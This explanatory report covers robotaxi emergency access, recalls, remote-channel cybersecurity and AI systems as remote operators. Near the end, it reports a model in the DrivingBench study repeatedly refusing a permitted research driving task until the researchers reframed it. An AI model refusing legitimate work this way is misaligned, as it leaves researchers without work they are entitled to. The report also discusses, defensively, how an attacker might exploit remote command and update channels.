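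Police and firefighters need Waymo's permission to drive one of its cars away. To request it, they can call a 24-hour line, scan a code on a front window or press one of the steering-wheel buttons. They identify themselves and the car, then ask for manual mode. Waymo's staff may require proof of identity before authorising it. Once the gear selector responds, an officer can drive the car like any other.

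The start-stop button should also work again. If it does not, the crew can cut two cables at the 12-volt battery and disconnect the high-voltage battery with a key under the rear seat. A flatbed tow truck should then carry the car.

A police officer therefore cannot use the steering wheel until someone at Waymo unlocks it. The guide describes no other way to enter manual mode, and it does not specify how long authorisation takes or what counts as proof of identity. If a crew cannot reach the company in an emergency, Waymo accepts that they will move the car by whatever means are appropriate, probably damaging its sensors.

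Other designers have fitted vehicles with a switch that people at the scene can use. In Motional's Ioniq 5, emergency crews press a red button to turn off autonomous mode, and an icon then disappears from the main display. Kodiak, which makes driverless truck systems, puts a switch in a labelled box on the driver's side of the cab, and turning it off disables the truck.

### The same job without a steering wheel

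With a Cybercab, the crew asks Tesla to immobilise the car, by telephone or through speakers on the door pillars. They then block the car in front, behind and at the sides, where its cameras can see the obstacles. If they cannot reach Tesla, they should block the car before touching it. Next they chock the wheels, open a door and wait for Tesla to confirm that the car will not start driving again.

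To disable the car completely, firefighters have to reach the cable loop under the bonnet, which may be hard to open. While the car has low-voltage power, Tesla has to open the bonnet remotely or send a team. If the power has failed, the crew can open it with a 48-volt external supply, but not with a common 12-volt jump starter. If the car has power but no connection, neither remote opening nor the external supply will work. The crew would then have to use a second loop, which they reach by cutting into the trim behind the right-hand seat.

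Some steps that make a Cybercab safe also make it harder to move. Emergency crews may push the car only a very short distance, and its parking brake comes on if the low-voltage power fails or the car rolls faster than 5 mph (8 km/h). Crews therefore can't push it once they have cut all the power. Tesla advises against reconnecting low-voltage power after a collision because of the fire risk, so a crashed car with a dead battery has to wait for a tow truck that can lift all four wheels.

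The guide does not explain how a crew would put the car in neutral without Tesla's help. Gizmodo also found it unclear when crews could use the "onboard vehicle controls" that Tesla mentions.

Zoox reserves more control for its own staff, and only a remote operator or a Zoox employee at the scene can turn off autonomous mode. Green lights on the end panels mean the mode is on, while orange, purple or unlit lights mean it is off. If the vehicle cannot move under its own power, a tow truck must remove it. Even Zoox's crew at the scene cannot release the electronic parking brake, so the tow crew has to slide wheel skates under all four tyres of the 2,650 kg vehicle.

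If no Zoox employee is available, police may push the vehicle with the reinforced bumper of a patrol car, though Zoox warns that this could damage the sensors. In the same plan, Zoox also warns that towing the vehicle with its wheels on the ground may overheat the high-voltage system, but it does not explain whether a short push carries that risk.

| Task | Waymo Jaguar | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox robotaxi |
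|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it from driving off | Open a door | Open a door, then wait for Tesla's confirmation | Have Zoox turn off autonomous mode |
| Move it under its own power | An officer drives, once Waymo authorises it | Tesla moves it remotely | The ADS drives, with advice from Zoox |
| Push it | If Waymo is unreachable; sensor damage likely | A very short distance, in neutral, with low-voltage power | If no Zoox employee is available; sensor damage possible |
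| Tow it | On a flatbed | With all four wheels off the ground | Preferably on a flatbed, using wheel skates to load it |

### Documented delays and claimed harm

Tandon and colleagues list 11 incidents from 2022 to 2026 in their survey of stopping failures. Six involve police, firefighters or ambulance crews. In one, a car drove away from officers during a traffic stop, and in another, cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. But five of the 11 come from coverage of a single hearing, one concerns a food delivery robot, and none includes how long an obstruction lasted. According to one entry, a driverless car prevented police from responding to a mass shooting, but the table gives no times or consequences.

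A 2026 case in Austin is better documented. After a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a driverless car stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Moon (2026) reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that a police officer drove the car away and that the ambulance lost a few minutes. To establish whether the delay harmed anyone, investigators would have to compare the ambulance's arrival time with its patient's condition and with what other crews were already doing.

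The officer could clear the road in minutes because the car had a steering wheel. With a Cybercab in the same place, the officer would have needed Tesla to move it or help push it.

A steering wheel also makes it easier for a company to hand its work to the police. In a recording obtained by TechCrunch, a Waymo employee told a 911 dispatcher that a car could not turn around at a closed road, and wanted officers at the scene to drive it away. This account is second-hand, from *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*, The Verge Today's copy of a note in The Verge.

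On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a functional insufficiency, an engineering term meaning that a system works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement.

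The letter is good evidence that the regulator considers the problem common, but it doesn't establish how common, because Morrison gave no incident numbers, dates or delays. CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* points out that he also named no companies. It cites local media reports from Dallas that a Waymo partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building in late May. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* infers that the letter was aimed mainly at Waymo. Zoox had a problem too, and later recalled its 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*.

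The 40-minute ambulance delay during the San Francisco blackout was much longer than the one in Austin, though the blackout may also have slowed the San Francisco ambulance in other ways.

Waymo reports that it has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person, at over 150 agencies. Training can shorten the time it takes to move a stopped car, but it doesn't keep a car from driving into an emergency scene.

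### Why is it hard to obey a person in the road?

A police officer can override a junction's normal rules with a raised hand. The ADS has to detect the hand, recognise that the person signalling has authority, work out which vehicles the signal is meant for, and remember it. In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls over failures of this kind. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

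The recall over manually controlled junctions followed a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry knows that the instruction still applies, but an ADS that keeps rebuilding its picture of the road can act as if the officer has gone, unless its designers have made it remember the instruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

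The same weakness led to Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In both cases the car responded correctly at first but stopped waiting too soon. A car could also make the opposite error, holding an instruction for so long that it remains stopped at the junction after the officer has left.

The second recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had already reported a similar defect in July. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could drive at speed in freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The new filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

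In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass a rolling roadblock that police were using to hold back freeway traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a rolling roadblock, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, usually so that crews ahead can clear debris or a crash. Drivers have to work out without a sign that they should stay behind the patrol car. When Hogan first encountered a rolling roadblock, he did not know what it was, but he guessed what the officer wanted and slowed down.

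California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It found that their repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide on 18 November and filed both recalls the next day. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

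Waymo said the recalls would "strengthen" how its software handles these situations, and that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That may well be true, but it does not address the regulator's concern. Road workers depend on drivers staying out of closed lanes, and a car that enters one endangers them even if it hits nobody.

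### After the collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried into the road from between two vehicles. An empty Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported only minor injuries. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives these details but no probable cause.

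The car braked without any input from the remote agent, who then called 911 and directed it to the kerb. This broadly follows the procedure in Waymo's guide. After a collision, the car brakes to a stop and alerts the company's staff, who call the emergency services if necessary and may send a roadside crew.

A driver at the scene could also have got out, checked the girl for injuries and spoken to whoever was with her. A remote agent can at best talk to people through the car. The NTSB has not said whether the agent did so, how long the agent took to call 911, or how the agent checked that the way was clear before the car moved. Moving to the kerb reopened the lane but changed the scene before the police had seen it. That was reasonable once the girl had walked away, but it would have been dangerous with someone under the car, as in the Cruise collision.

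### Who should be able to command a car from the roadside?

Hogan asks what happens if the person waving a robotaxi through a red light is not a police officer. Whether the car needs proof of authority should depend on the command. Anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so it makes little sense to require a badge for a signal to stop. A false order to go is more dangerous because it can send the car into crossing traffic, while a false order to stop usually just delays the car by a few minutes.

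An ADS could therefore obey a signal to stop from almost anybody but require stronger evidence before obeying a signal to go. A uniform, a patrol car with flashing lights and other drivers following the same signals would all count as evidence. Even then, the car should treat a wave as permission to go and keep checking for traffic and pedestrians. If the evidence is weak, it can ask a remote agent.

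If anyone can stop the car, a stranger could trap a passenger inside. A remote operator watching the cameras therefore needs to be able to call the police and, once the path is clear, let the car move again. Zoox seems to have considered hostile strangers, since its operators can play a recorded warning to keep away from the vehicle.

Requests to drive the car or have it moved need the strictest identity check. Tesla checks uniforms and badges by camera, while Kodiak asks callers for their name, agency and badge number. An impostor could buy a uniform and invent a number, and a remote worker watching compressed video may not recognise a fake badge. It would be safer for the company to call the police dispatch centre, on a number it already holds, and confirm that an officer is at the car's location. This should take little time on a normal day, but the lines may be jammed in a disaster.

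An electronic key in each patrol car would work without a telephone line, but a thief could steal or copy it. Limiting the key to controlling one nearby car at walking speed for a few minutes would reduce the damage. Firefighters facing immediate danger should not have to prove anything, and they don't have to when they use crude methods such as cutting a Cybercab's cable loop. An impostor could also cut the loop, but the car would then be unable to drive.

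The joystick on the Cybercab's touchscreen may already give Tesla the hardware it needs to let police move the car. Tesla could unlock it for a verified officer to use at very low speed, which would restore some of the control police lost when the steering wheel was removed. The officer would still need Tesla to answer the call and the touchscreen to work.

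## What if someone else gains control of the remote channel?

If a company can stop, release or redirect a car remotely, an attacker who breaks into the remote channel may be able to do the same. Remote operators may be an important safeguard but can also add new risks, as Markey (2026) wrote when he asked NHTSA to investigate them.

Any connected car is vulnerable to a remote takeover, but this matters more when remote commands are the main way to intervene. An attacker who controls the channel may also shut out the company's staff, and nobody on board can steer or brake instead. A fleet's vehicles usually share the same servers and software, so a method that works on one may work on thousands.

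Attackers can often get in through software outside the car. Srijita Basu and colleagues at two universities in Gothenburg studied 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and 2024. The share in phone apps, web services and cloud systems had almost tripled in a decade, according to Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026). Some of that increase may be due to researchers now examining those systems more, and the study counted vulnerabilities rather than attacks.

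### The Jeep on the freeway

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek revealed that they had remotely hijacked a 2014 Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it on an elevated freeway in St Louis, according to Tom's Guide's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix*. They exploited a flaw in Uconnect, the car's entertainment and internet system. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could use the flaw to stop the engine and disable the brakes.

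The Jeep had a full set of onboard controls, but a brake pedal doesn't help once an attacker has disabled the brakes. A wheel and pedals protect people from a hijack only if they still work when someone else controls the car's computers. In a drive-by-wire car, that depends on whether the control units prioritize inputs from the wheel and pedals over commands from the network.

Miller and Valasek demonstrated the attack on a Jeep. Its manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, inferred that other models with the same radios were vulnerable and recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. NHTSA (2015) recorded no crashes or injuries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* reports that Fiat Chrysler said no unauthorised remote hack of its vehicles had ever occurred in the real world, though the company could only speak for attacks it knew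 about.

The attack required access to the mobile network of the American carrier Sprint, according to CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015). Sprint blocked this route on 22 July, which immediately ended the long-distance threat. Repairing the cars took much longer, because owners had to install the new software from a USB drive or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows that 38% of the vehicles had been repaired by October 2015, and the 2017 edition shows almost 99% by July 2017.

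### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain that blocked outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach the control system for its bus's battery and power supply over a mobile connection, which it used for software updates and diagnostics.

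Ruter concluded that the manufacturer, Yutong, could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. It did not report that anyone had done so, in the test or in service, or claim that Yutong could steer the bus. The access was poorly hidden for a secret backdoor, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025).

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because being able to cut a bus's power does not mean being able to drive it, and a promise to request approval does not limit what the connection can do. Experts had also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong used. The platform's provider has since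 fixed them, but an outsider might have been able to exploit the connection before then without Yutong's help.

Newsday points out that these buses have human drivers, so someone on board could respond if the power failed. Ruter expects the risk to grow as buses become more automated. For now, the Yutong bus has a single connection to its critical functions, which makes it easy to isolate. Ruter is introducing a delay so it can inspect updates before they reach the bus, and is developing firewalls that keep control local.

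The VDL bus cannot receive wireless updates, so attackers cannot use that route, but a mechanic has to install every security fix. In Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely*, the eSync Alliance, an industry group that promotes wireless updates, warns that a flaw in a car's brake or steering controller may remain for months until the owner visits a workshop. The group has an interest in wider use of wireless updates, but the Jeep recall supports its warning about delays.

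### Break-ins and outages in 2026

In early 2026, researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry broke into the login servers of two car brands, which they agreed not to name. They took over a test account, then unlocked and started a car with its owner present. Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* reports that they could have opened a session for any customer on those servers, though they tried this only on cars they owned or had permission to use. The brands fixed the flaw about two hours after hearing of it. iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* reports that the pair could also stop cars remotely. Neither report describes control of the steering or brakes.

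Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes a closer parallel to a robotaxi company's control room, the staff console for Subaru's connected cars. In November 2024, Curry and Shah found a flaw in the console that let them start, stop, lock, unlock and locate any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan.

Attackers can also get in through a contractor's systems. The security company Kaspersky audited an unnamed carmaker and got from a contractor's public application to the system that communicates with all of the maker's connected cars. IT-Online's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) reports that attackers could have forced gear changes or switched off engines while cars were moving, but it does not describe a test on a moving car.

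Criminals or hostile states can also strand drivers without sending commands to their cars. On 26 January 2026, a cyberattack disrupted Delta, a Russian company that provides alarms for homes and vehicles. Delta admitted that its systems could not withstand the attack, according to The Record's *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted*. *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) relays local reports that owners could not unlock or start their cars, and that some engines jammed during a journey. The engine failures are the most alarming of these reports, but also the least well established.

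A cyberattack on Intoxalock, an American maker of breathalysers that courts order some drivers to use, had a similar effect in March. Slashdot's *Cyberattack on a Car Breathalyzer Firm Leaves Drivers Stuck* quotes Wired's report that some drivers could not start their cars because the devices could not contact the company. About 150,000 people use the devices each day, but nobody has said how many were stranded.

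These cases show that attackers can reach the servers behind many cars, and that a car that needs a server's permission to start can fail when the server does. None of them involved a robotaxi, and they do not show that anyone can take over a driverless fleet.

### What a hijacker could do to a robotaxi

The danger depends on which commands the attacker can send.

| What the attacker controls | Possible harm | Main protection in the vehicle |
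|---|---|---|
| Answers to the ADS's questions | The car moves when it should wait | The ADS's own check of the scene |
| Stop and release commands | One car, or the whole fleet, blocks the road | Limits on when and where the car obeys |
| Remote driving | The car hits something at low speed | A speed limit and automatic emergency braking |
| Software updates | Any of the above, with the protections removed | A check that the update is genuine |

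Software updates are the most dangerous of these because they can replace the code that enforces every other limit. Even if a company forbids remote driving, an attacker who controls the update channel could change how the car drives.

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, described remote guidance as "just one additional input". Senator Markey replied that using overseas staff could create "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to Tangermann, in *It Turns Out Waymos Are Being Controlled by Workers in the Philippines*. Markey gave no example of an attack. Peña's design would limit what an intruder at a remote desk could do, but the intruder could still give wrong answers on purpose, and the school bus case in Austin showed that a car can act on a wrong answer.

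Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice-president, told the same hearing that the controls for starting, stopping and turning are in a core layer that nobody outside the vehicle can reach (Auto.cz's *Jsou robotaxi podvod?* gives his statement in Czech). Yet VICE's *Who's Really Driving Your Tesla Robotaxi?* reports that Tesla's operators can drive a robotaxi remotely. Both statements can be true if other software in the car receives the operator's commands and controls whether they reach the core layer. An attacker would then try to feed that software false inputs or take it over, instead of attacking the core layer.

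### How a vehicle can protect itself

A vehicle must first check that a command is genuine. The company can sign each command with a secret key, and the vehicle can verify the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. If anyone alters the command on the way, the check fails. The signed message should also name the vehicle and include a serial number and an expiry time. Otherwise an attacker could record a real "release" command and send it again when the vehicle is waiting for a pedestrian.

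The Subaru case illustrates a limit of authentication. A signature proves that a message came from the company's system, but an intruder or a dishonest employee may have sent it from a staff console. The company therefore has to restrict what each account can do, and the vehicle has to refuse some commands even when the signature is valid.

A remote channel that accepts only a few commands, such as "stop at the next safe place", gives an attacker less freedom than one that accepts a stream of steering angles. The car itself should also enforce speed limits such as Tesla's 10 mph, because an intruder who controls the company's servers could switch off a limit enforced only there.

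A command that is harmless to one car can cause trouble if thousands of cars carry it out together. A false stop order to a whole fleet at rush hour could recreate the worst of the San Francisco blackout. If each staff console could command only one car every 30 seconds, an intruder at one console would need 25 hours to stop 3,000 cars, which would give the company time to notice. But the company may need to stop the fleet quickly itself, so it could keep a separate fleet-wide command that requires keys from two senior employees.

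Separating entertainment and phone connections from the driving systems addresses the weakness that exposed the Jeep, but an intruder can still reach other functions. In a Hungarian demonstration in November 2026, researchers from PCA Cyber Security used Bluetooth flaws to hack into a Volkswagen ID.4, record a conversation and operate the heating, wipers and sunroof, according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*. The report does not mention control of steering or braking. The attacker would have to be nearby, and someone would have to accept the connection. Volkswagen denied any safety risk but took 18 months to provide a fix.

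The last defence is a physical cut-off that works without a network. One kind disconnects the car's radios, and the ADS then ends the trip by itself. This blocks new commands but does not remove malicious software already running, and it also cuts off the company's help. Another kind cuts power to the motors or applies the brakes through its own wiring, so it still works if an attacker controls the main computer. However, it cannot choose a safe place to stop or allow for the traffic behind.

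A Cybercab passenger has no reliable way to stop the car during an attack, because an attacker who controlled the car's software might be able to make it ignore the Stop button. A separate brake circuit in the cabin would provide one.

### The duties in UN Regulation No. 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of approving a vehicle type for sale. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States does not use this approval system, so the regulation does not bind robotaxi companies there.

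A manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cyber risks, and the certificate lasts no more than three years. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, including those from suppliers and outside systems, then put proportionate protections in place and test them. The approval authority also tests a vehicle, and can refuse or withdraw approval if the protections are inadequate. After sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks and report at least once a year. Its duties continue until no vehicle of the type is in use.

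An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including abuse by staff, attacks on company servers, misuse of remote functions, and insecure entertainment apps that give access to other systems. For the risks that apply, the manufacturer must normally adopt the listed protections. For example, the vehicle must verify that incoming messages are genuine and unaltered, and staff should have only the access they need. If vehicles depend on a server, the manufacturer needs a way to recover from an outage, a protection that Delta's customers lacked. A companion rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains.

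The regulation does not require a small command set or a physical cut-off. A manufacturer could comply with a car that nobody on board can stop independently, if the authority accepts the car's other protections. This leaves room for different designs, but much depends on how critically the authority examines the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

### The thief and the abusive passenger

A local override helps people defend against a hijacked link, but it also gives anyone who can reach it some power over the car. A thief could use a working steering wheel to take the car, and an angry or drunk passenger could use it to endanger everyone nearby. UN Regulation No. 155 treats diagnostic ports, USB sockets and added hardware as possible routes for an attack, and an override would need similar protection.

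Criminals can still ride in robotaxis that have no steering wheel. *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo* (Hughes, 2026) describes a suspect in San Francisco who rode to and from the scene as an ordinary passenger. But a passenger who cannot control the car cannot flee at high speed or aim it at someone.

Anti-theft systems can also lock out a car's rightful owner. Hundreds of cars in Russia, mostly Porsches and BMWs, would not start after their factory-fitted systems blocked them, according to Russian Life's *Traffic-Jammed* (2026). The cause was still under investigation in January, and nobody had shown that it was an attack.

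Misuse of a local override would probably be more common than a hijack but smaller in scale. If a passenger misused a working steering wheel on one trip in 100,000 (an invented rate), Waymo's roughly 400,000 weekly trips would produce about 200 cases a year, each involving one car. A fleet-wide hijack might never happen, but it could put thousands of cars under hostile control within minutes. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, so a company cannot settle the question by comparing averages.

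Separating the power to stop from the power to drive can reduce the conflict between letting people onboard override a hijacked car and preventing them from misusing that override. An independent stop control is of little use to a thief because it only stops the car. An abusive passenger could still use it in a tunnel or a fast lane, so the control needs a cover, an alarm and a camera, and the brakes should act firmly but not at full force. Steering and acceleration could stay locked until an employee arrives with a physical key that works offline. That key would not help a passenger in a moving car, but it would let the company recover a hijacked vehicle without trusting the remote channel.

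## What changes when the remote operator is an AI system?

An automated assistant is an AI system, often built on a language model, that receives instructions and sends commands to a vehicle or advice to its ADS. Most recent experiments use vision-language models, which take in images as well as text and can describe a camera image, answer a question about it or pick one of several paths drawn on it. Remote staff at robotaxi companies do much the same work, so a company short of staff has an obvious reason to try such a model.

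The standard vocabulary does not yet cover AI remote operators. SAE International's standard J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice from "a remotely located human", so under that definition an AI that sent a car the same advice would not be giving remote assistance. Shi and colleagues accept that a remote operator could in principle be automated, but they treat this as a future concept and leave it out of their framework. They cite Chehwan (2024) for the idea, a short slide presentation on driverless shuttles in France. The slides mention a supervision centre 500 km from one site and "Human / Machine interaction" but do not describe an automated operator.

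This gap in the definition could mislead the public. A company could count a model in its data centre as part of the ADS and report that its cars hardly ever need remote assistance, even though the cars would drive no better without a connection.

### Who can override the assistant, and how fast?

An AI can answer the questions that a vehicle now sends to remote staff, draft a route for people to check before sending it, or issue commands that the vehicle carries out at once. The chance of correcting an error depends on which of these it does.

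| What the assistant does | Who can override it | Channel | Time available or needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the vehicle's questions | The ADS, or a remote human who is watching | A check on board, or the mobile network | The ADS can refuse before the car moves; a human needs several seconds |
| Drafts a route for people to check | The reviewers | Their own workstation, before they send the plan | As long as they like before sending; afterwards, at least the delay of the link |
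| Commands the vehicle directly | Anyone with a separate brake or stop control | A pedal, a button or a separate remote command | A second or two at a pedal; several seconds from a remote desk |

The figure of several seconds comes from the Newcastle truck trial. A company that automates the job to cut staff will probably not pay someone to watch every answer. The ADS's own check may then be the only override that works in time.

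### Advice from a model in the cloud

*Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a robotaxi's exchange with its remote staff. A simulated car carried a small vision-language model that described the road, and fixed rules turned its description into "proceed", "slow" or "stop". When the hazard appeared to grow, the car sent three camera views to a larger model in the cloud, which recommended a manoeuvre but, like the onboard model, could not steer or brake.

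The car discarded advice if the cloud model's self-reported confidence was below 0.60. It also discarded a lane-change recommendation after five seconds and most other advice after two. Before changing lanes, it checked that the new lane ran in the same direction and had 20 m clear ahead and 10 m behind. An emergency brake worked independently of both models.

The researchers ran each version of the system 40 times, ten in each of four situations. With only the onboard model, the car completed 30 runs and stopped short of all ten roadworks closures, much as a stuck robotaxi would. With cloud advice, it completed all 40. No version crashed. The emergency brake activated 11 times when the car requested advice every three seconds, and five times when it had the onboard model and requested advice mainly as hazards grew.

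The cloud model did what a remote human would otherwise have had to do at the roadworks. The trial is weaker evidence about safety, because the emergency brake took its distances directly from the simulator, which no real car can do. The task also became harder when the closure appeared late, and the two versions with cloud advice then completed 18 and 17 of 20 runs under normal network conditions.

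In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on a small research vessel in a Norwegian harbour. After an alert, the vessel has to act sensibly until a remote human takes over. Software draws as many as 15 short paths over open water on a camera image, and a vision-language model picks one or holds the vessel in position. The team tried this on pictures of 40 scenes with diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs, using an image generator to add the fires and signs. At least 11 people judged the options in each scene.

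The best model's majority choice over three calls was acceptable to people in 68% of scenes. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45%, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (52–80% for the model, 35–65% for the starboard rule), so the model's advantage is plausible but not certain. A bad choice in about a third of scenes may be tolerable in a vessel moving at one knot along a path that other software has already screened, with a human about to take over. A car in traffic has none of these protections unless its designers add them.

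### Two AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a generative model to plan two drives for Perseverance, the car-sized Mars rover. Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples in images taken from orbit, then used these features and slope data to generate a continuous path with waypoints.

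The model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that JPL's engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

JPL ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions and any hazards along the route. The rover's human drivers also reviewed the route and made small changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did. The model had not received those photographs, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. NASA JPL describes the route as the work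 of AI without human route planners, but that description fits the AI's draft better than the plan sent to the rover.

Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December. Its onboard navigation system can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so the rover still selected some of the route itself. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the human planners use a reconstruction of the drive to see why the rover selected one path over another.

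Two successful drives show that the whole process, including the simulation and the human corrections, can work. They are too few to estimate the model's error rate, and neither organisation compares the route with one that people planned over the same ground. The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time, which would be a gain, but Anthropic published that estimate and has an interest in it.

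### Why a rover can wait for review

On those days a signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars. Nobody on Earth could have stopped the rover in time if it had started towards a hazard, so people had to find mistakes before they sent the plan. They could take their time because a parked rover blocks nobody and the terrain would be the same the next day. Waiting took time away from research, but a bad plan could have ended the mission. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got free.

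Perseverance is also very slow. Its second drive averaged about 1.6 m a minute over two and a half hours. At that speed, it would cover about 33 m while a signal travelled from Earth. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2.4 seconds. A car also shares the road with other people, so a cyclist could enter a path after a reviewer had approved it as safe but before the approval reached the car.

Some of a robotaxi's decisions can wait for review, as the rover's can. If a car has stopped safely at a closed road, a person could take a minute to check an AI's proposed detour on a map before the car sets off. A company can also review general rules in advance, such as how its cars should treat dark traffic signals. But a person can't use either kind of review to approve each movement in a busy junction.

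### Direct commands to a Toyota Corolla

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let general-purpose models drive a real car around a car park. Each model could request camera pictures, brake, or send a command that set the car's steering, its speed and how long the command lasted. The car kept carrying out the current command, at up to 3.5 m/s (about 13 km/h), while the model worked out the next one. When a command expired, the car braked.

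The course ran 127 m between cones, and each model had up to three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, 4 minutes 44 seconds after its first command. It averaged less than half a metre per second. None of the others finished. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45% on its third attempt, while the best attempts by xAI's Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol covered 11% and 6%. For comparison, the researchers say sixteen-year-olds can steer around a cone course in well under a minute.

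Models misjudged which side of a row of cones the lane was on, or acted on old pictures. During development the car once moved 2.4 m while a model was planning. Two of the four models described their mistakes accurately afterwards but drove much the same way on the next attempt. One session per model is too little to rank them firmly, and they probably weren't specially trained to drive. Still, eight of the 11 attempts failed at the first turn of an empty car park.

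A safety driver braked when an attempt went wrong. The models could also brake, but only by sending a command. If the control software rejected a new command, the previous one kept running. That makes sense when someone in the car is ready to brake, but a car without onboard controls could keep following a faulty command after the software rejects the correction.

Some models also refused to drive. GPT-6 Astra often refused until the researchers changed how they described the task and what the tools reported. Yet Ramabadran and colleagues cite another test in which the same model refused only two of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. Designers therefore cannot rely on a model to refuse dangerous commands or accept harmless ones. If a robotaxi were stranded in a junction, a refusal would leave it stuck there, just as an unanswered request would.

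### The voice command that turned off the headlights

An assistant can also endanger people in a car that has a steering wheel, if it replaces a switch. On the night of 25 February 2026, a driver on a motorway told a Lynk & Co Z20, a Chinese electric car, to turn off its reading lights, and it turned off its headlights instead. According to CarNewsChina's *Car crashes after voice command kills headlights* (2026), the driver repeatedly asked it to turn them back on, and the system replied that it could not. The car then hit a guardrail. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported no injuries.

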